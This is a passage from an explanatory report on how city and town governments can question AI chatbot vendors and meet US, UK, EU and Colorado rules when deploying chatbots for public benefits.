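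Answers about training data vary in the same way. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". The vendor of a writing tool explained that it trained on a random sample of text from individual free accounts, after removing identifying details. That answer got a 3. A city can learn from it that employees who sign up for the free version may be giving the vendor their drafts to train on, and can then buy business accounts or ban the tool.

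### Why vendors hold back

Many vendors treated the FactSheet as advertising. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so one may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some vendors answered the performance question with figures meant to sell the product, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist at a city agency didn't want to hear how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

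Vendors also worried that competitors could see what they told cities, because US public records laws often let anyone request what a company has sent to a government. One vendor said the information "could get right into your competitor's hands". Small firms were especially cautious because they had few lawyers to advise them.

Many vendors also lacked the information. They build products on language models from larger companies, which may not tell them what the training data contained. Some vendors suggested that the form let them pick the model they use from a list.

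For these reasons, a vendor might reasonably keep its instructions to the model secret, and it can't describe training data it has never seen. But neither reason explains why 21 vendors gave no performance results. A competitor can't copy a chatbot from its error rate, and a vendor can test its finished product even if it rents the underlying model. Some of the 21 may never have run a proper test, and others may have withheld results they thought would hurt sales.

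That second worry is reasonable as long as disclosure is voluntary. A busy buyer may choose a vendor that claims "high accuracy" over one that reports "79.5%", even though the latter was more open and its product may be better. Buyers can correct for this by treating a missing figure as a bad sign.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states require vendor fact sheets before they award or renew a contract. This would help a town whose vendor refuses to fill one in, but all 39 vendors in the study had filled one in and over half still reported no results. A mandate would therefore need to specify minimum contents, such as the number of test questions, the number of wrong answers and the test date.

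### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation between buyer and vendor than as proof that a system is good. A vague answer shows the buyer where to ask more, and the form gives both sides a shared vocabulary. One agency's privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone and recommend adding pilots, system tests and independent audits.

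This is a sensible way to use the form, although the evidence that such conversations lead to better disclosure is thin. It comes from interviews with people already active in the coalition, and the researchers, who volunteered there too, didn't compare vendors' first answers with their answers after follow-up questions. Johnson and colleagues also heard many stories of vendors who refused to answer even when cities pressed them. For instance, vendors withheld accuracy figures for different groups of residents and wouldn't say whether they would train models on city data.

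To question vendors, a city also needs someone who can judge their answers. A privacy specialist in a large city told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how closely a model's predictions match what happened, but didn't know what value counted as good. Several interviewees wanted fixed thresholds. The coalition's tools leave each city to set its own, which is defensible because an error rate that is fine for a pothole finder could be terrible for a benefits chatbot.

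A buyer can avoid much of this by asking about people instead of statistics: "If 1,000 residents use this, how many will get a wrong answer, and what will happen to them?" The vendor then has to convert the statistics, and the buyer only has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

### Questions a buyer without expertise can ask

The left-hand column below paraphrases answers that vendors gave on real FactSheets. None of the follow-up questions requires technical knowledge.

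| What the vendor wrote | What to ask next |
|---|---|
| Our system has high accuracy | How many questions did you test, who wrote them, and who decided which answers were right? |
| It is 90% accurate in our internal tests | Can we see ten of the wrong answers? |
| It cuts report-writing time by 70% to 90% | Does that include the time staff spend correcting the reports? |
| Results depend on how you use it | Here is our plan. Which questions should it refuse to answer? |
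| A person reviews the output to manage bias | Is that your employee or ours, and how many answers can they check in a day? |
| We update the model frequently | Will you tell us before each update, and can we keep the old version while we test the new one? |
| We trained it on varied data from the internet | Will you train anything on what our staff and residents type? |

The request to see wrong answers is probably the most useful. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so a vendor that doesn't provide ten either hasn't looked for them or doesn't want to share them. The examples also let someone who knows the subject judge how serious the mistakes are. A parking clerk who knows nothing about language models can tell that a wrong permit deadline matters more than an outdated office name.

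Three more questions concern the contract. How many support calls does the price include, and how quickly does someone answer? Can staff try the system with fifty of their own questions before anyone signs? Can the buyer speak to a customer who stopped using it? A vendor may refuse the last request, but former customers have less reason than current ones to defend their choice.

If the vendor won't answer, the buyer can decline to buy, as the IT director did. A small town with only one bidder may not want to do that, but it can still launch the system more narrowly. For example, staff could use it to draft answers and check every one, as Citizens Advice did with Caddy.

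If the vendor answers, the buyer should get the answers in writing and ask a lawyer to attach them to the contract, so that the city has a remedy if any are false. The fifty questions are still worth asking, because grading the answers takes about a working day and the result will be about the city's own residents instead of the vendor's test data.

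## What laws and official guidance ask of organizations that only use AI

Few laws require organizations that use a chatbot to test it, so a city that tries fifty of its own questions on one before signing a contract usually does so by choice. Suppose a town of 20,000 people, with two IT staff, wants a vendor's chatbot to answer questions about benefits such as help with heating bills. The rules the town must follow depend on where it is and what the chatbot does. An *information chatbot* uses the town's web pages to explain the benefit rules. A *screening chatbot* asks for a resident's income and household size, and the benefits office relies on the result when it decides on the application.

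| Text | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21, on using AI | Federal agencies | Agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards |
| US memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI | Federal agencies | Issued in April 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Voluntary since 2023 |
| UK government's AI Playbook | Nobody by law | Guidance for public bodies since 2025 |
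| EU AI Act | Organizations that supply or use AI in the EU, including public bodies | Some duties apply; most duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | "A person doing business in Colorado" | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Federal rules a town can borrow

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) has the most detailed checklist in the table, but the town has no duty to follow it. This memorandum, M-25-21, from White House budget director Russell Vought, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI" in federal agencies.

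AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including "ability to apply for, or adjudication of, requests for critical federal services". A federal agency's screening chatbot would almost certainly qualify, even if an employee made the final decision.

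The information chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a resident mentions her pension and the chatbot wrongly replies that she earns too much for help with heating. She never applies, so the benefits office makes no decision that could be based on the chatbot's output. Yet she loses the same money she would have lost if an official had refused her. The memorandum's discussion of risk mentions AI that "silently declines to take an action", so a cautious town would treat a chatbot that might answer such questions as high-impact.

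Before launching a high-impact system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects real use. An agency that can't see the vendor's code or model must test by other means, such as "querying the AI service and observing the outputs". The town's caseworkers could do this with questions from their own phone line.

The agency must also write an impact assessment. For the town, this would cover:

- what the chatbot is for, and how its expected benefit compares with the current service
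- whether the data behind it suits that purpose
- how it could affect residents' privacy and rights
- what it costs and what it might save
- when staff will reassess it
- comments from a reviewer who did not help develop it
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The signature is useful and takes little effort. Auditors of New York's MyCity chatbot could not find out who had decided that its test results were good enough, and a signed page would have recorded the name.

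After launch, agencies must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies must also reassess the system after a "significant modification", which includes a change to its functions that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The generative feature that Tessa's vendor added would count as such a change.

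Pilots are exempt if they are of "limited scale and duration", the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out when possible. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. For example, the town could invite 50 residents to try the chatbot for six weeks while the phone line stays open. MyCity's beta probably would not have qualified because it was open to everyone for more than two years.

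The companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. M-25-21 also recommends contract terms that stop vendors from training their commercial products on government data without permission, and that avoid dependence on a single vendor. It advises agencies to check that vendors haven't trained their systems on the test data. (The GovAI Coalition's templates offer ready-made wording for some of these terms.)

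A town that borrows this checklist probably won't have to replace it soon. According to the IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, the two memoranda closely resemble the Biden administration's rules. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the IAPP that the similarities showed a growing consensus on good practice.

### Voluntary guidance from NIST and the UK

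The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into four functions. Under *govern*, a town considering a chatbot would name the person who can switch it off. Under *map*, staff would write down who will use it and how a wrong answer could hurt them. Under *measure*, they would test it. Under *manage*, they would decide whether to go ahead and plan for failures. The framework leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept.

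An English town council could use the UK government's AI Playbook in the same way. Its ten principles include keeping meaningful human control at the right stages and working with purchasing staff from the start. If a chatbot answers the public directly, the council would have to keep that control through testing, monitoring and giving users a way to reach a person. The council's legal duties on data protection and equality apply whether or not it follows the Playbook.

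None of the texts in the table sets a minimum accuracy for launch. Even if the town followed all of them, it would still have to decide whether 90% correct is good enough for questions about heating money.

### Europe's duties and their new dates

If the town is in the European Union, the AI Act binds it as a deployer. The screening chatbot is high-risk because the Act lists evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits as a high-risk use.

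The duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

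From December 2027, a town with a screening chatbot will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the chatbot, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is being used. As a public body, the town must also register its use. Before first using the chatbot, the town must complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which describes who the system could harm, how, and what the town will do about it.

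A system already on the market before the new date can be exempt from these duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The original Act limited this exemption for public authorities, requiring them to make older systems comply by August 2030.

The information chatbot is probably not high-risk if it only explains rules, though the boundary isn't always clear. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Two lighter duties already apply. The vendor must design the chatbot so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Act's transparency duties were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. The town must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". A sensible start would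 be for caseworkers to spend an hour studying ten of the chatbot's wrong answers.

The riskiest rule for a small team applies when a deployer changes a system's purpose. If the town buys the information chatbot and, a year later, the benefits office starts using its replies to screen applications, the town could become the system's *provider*, with the much heavier duties of a company that builds high-risk AI. The original vendor would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but the 2026 amendment exempts vendors that clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will presumably add that restriction to their terms. The town's two IT staff could hardly do a provider's work, so the town needs an internal rule against using the chatbot for decisions.

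### Colorado's law, which is about to start

In Colorado, the town would face a law that replaces the AI act the legislature passed in 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The 2024 act required deployers to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both requirements and keeps duties on notices, disclosure and records.

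The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a *consequential decision*. To materially influence a decision, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Consequential decisions include those about "essential government services and public benefits, including eligibility and renewal determinations". The screening chatbot meets all of these criteria.

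The information chatbot can stay outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one. The town could write such a policy in an afternoon. The law would then not help the resident who wrongly believed she earned too much, because nobody at the town used the chatbot's answer to decide anything.

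The deployer must post a clear notice before using the screening chatbot. If the chatbot contributes to a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the chatbot's part in it. The applicant can then ask the deployer to correct wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to provide a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the original evidence, and must not simply default to the chatbot's output. The deployer must keep records for three years.

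The law does not require the town to test the chatbot before launch. The town could comply in full with a screening chatbot that is wrong a fifth of the time, as long as it posted the notice and handled the refusals properly. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, would still apply.

A small deployer may benefit more from the vendor's duties than from its own. The vendor must describe the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and give notice of material updates within a reasonable time. The National Eating Disorders Association says it got no such notice about Tessa.

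It is unclear whether the law applies to towns. A deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado", and the act doesn't specify whether that includes a local government. The act lists public benefits, which suggests that legislators had public services in mind, but they may have meant to cover only companies that run those services for the state. The town's lawyer should settle this before the IT staff spend time on compliance.

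The law doesn't exempt small organizations. The 2024 law had an exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but the legislature dropped it (GLACIS, 2026). It probably wouldn't have helped this town, because police officers, road crews and clerks count towards the 50 even if only two employees understand the software. California's new rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January, cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy act, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). That act applies to for-profit companies above certain limits on revenue or data.

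On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as Colorado's start date, but enforcement may start later. The AI developer xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice joined on its side. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the state attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request to block it. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general's formal rulemaking to file that request. Once enforcement begins, the attorney general must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before suing. ArentFox Schiff put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

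Colorado also passed a Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on the same day. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators must disclose that users are talking to AI, estimate users' ages, have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and report to the state every year. The town should ask its lawyer whether a benefits chatbot counts, because even an information chatbot that the first law doesn't cover might fall under this one.

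### Whether small organizations should be exempt

The case for an exemption is mostly about fixed costs. If the town's staff spend 60 hours on testing, an impact assessment, training and contract terms before launch, at $60 an hour, the work costs $3,600, or 18 cents per resident. A city of two million could spend ten times as much and pay less than 2 cents per resident. If the town's IT staff did all the work, it would also take three-quarters of the whole department's working week. A town that finds this too burdensome may give up on a useful chatbot, or launch one without telling anybody.

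Official cost figures are scarce. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That estimate doesn't include the fundamental rights impact assessment, which legislators added later. Colorado's legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to cover its own costs of implementing the state's act in 2026–27, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post. This small budget suggests that the state will inspect few towns.

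Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what compliance would cost. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants at least another year before the rules apply, but the complaint is reasonable, because without an estimate nobody can tell whether a small deployer needs relief. Crenshaw also objected that the state's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind later enforcement decisions.

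One argument against exempting small organizations is that the harm from a wrong answer depends on how people use the system, not on how many staff the deployer has. A resident who loses $600 in heating money is harmed just as much whether her town has two IT staff or two hundred. A small town's chatbot does harm fewer people in total, which is a fair reason for regulators to inspect it less often. But headcount is a poor measure of how many people a system can harm, since a company with five employees can run a screening system for an entire state.

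It makes more sense to reduce the paperwork for small organizations than to excuse them from testing. The EU has partly done this. It softened the AI literacy duty for everyone rather than exempting small deployers, so no employee has to reach a specific level. Its AI Office will write a questionnaire to simplify the fundamental rights impact assessment, and deployers can reuse parts of the data protection assessment they may already have done. Most of the other relief goes to small companies that build AI, so a town that only buys AI gets little from it. Those companies may use shorter forms but must keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required".

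### What auditors found in New York City

It is too early to know how well deployers comply with Colorado's law or the EU's high-risk rules, since neither has started. The best available evidence concerns a city's own policies. Tom DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, audited how New York City agencies governed their use of AI from January 2019 to November 2022. The sample included the police and the departments of education and buildings. DiNapoli's 2023 report found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". (The city's own comptroller later audited MyCity separately.)

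DiNapoli's office checked again in 2026 and found that, as of April, the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. But the risk assessments were "consultative or voluntary", and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. It still had no complete inventory, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for complaints from the public.

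When assessment is voluntary, the department most eager to launch is the least likely to ask for a review. Self-reported inventories can also be incomplete. The city's technology office replied that its March report listed a record number of tools, but a longer list may only mean that agencies use more AI. To find out what is missing, someone has to compare the list with another source, such as payments to software vendors. The town's two IT staff could do this in a day with a year of card statements, though free tools wouldn't appear on them.

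Laws that the City Council passed in 2025 require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and take complaints. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. That summer, City Hall told City & State that the office was moving ahead and had six positions in the budget. The city had announced nothing further when City & State published its article around the start of September.

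New York's record doesn't show that a small town would do worse. The town has far fewer tools to track, and one manager may already know about all of them. But the town can't copy New York's structure, because six positions is three times the town's entire IT staff.

### What two people can manage

The table combines the main requirements for the screening chatbot from laws and official guidance. The information chatbot needs less paperwork but the same kind of testing.

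| Who can do it | Task | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The town | State what staff may not use the chatbot for | One page |
| The town | Test it with real questions | Two or three days, with caseworkers grading |
| The town | Name who accepts the risk and who can switch it off | Two signatures |
| The town | Offer human review of refusals | The existing appeals process, with trained reviewers |
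| The vendor | Describe limitations and training data | A written answer attached to the contract |
| The vendor | Give version numbers, logs and notice of updates | Contract terms |
| The vendor | Tell users they are talking to AI | A message in the chat window |
| A shared service | Decide which laws apply | A lawyer working for several towns |
| A shared service | Check for bias | Pooled results |
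| A shared service | Review the impact assessment | Someone who didn't work on the chatbot |

The IT staff would depend on caseworkers to grade answers and review refusals, even for the tasks marked for the town. The vendor spends little per customer on its own tasks, and a town outside Colorado can still ask for what Colorado law requires vendors to provide.

A small town has too few cases to check for bias reliably, just as a very small hospital has too few to test a sepsis model. If only 15 people who speak little English apply for help in a year, a few wrong refusals could be due to chance, so towns that use the same chatbot would have to pool their results. The EU's 2026 amendment lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity for these checks under strict conditions, but doesn't require the checks.

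If both of the town's IT staff worked on the chatbot, neither can review it independently. M-25-21 calls for a reviewer from inside the agency, which a federal department can easily find. Two neighbouring towns could instead review each other's assessments, which would take perhaps a day each. Until the town has found a reviewer and a lawyer, it can launch the information chatbot as a small pilot and leave all eligibility decisions to its caseworkers.
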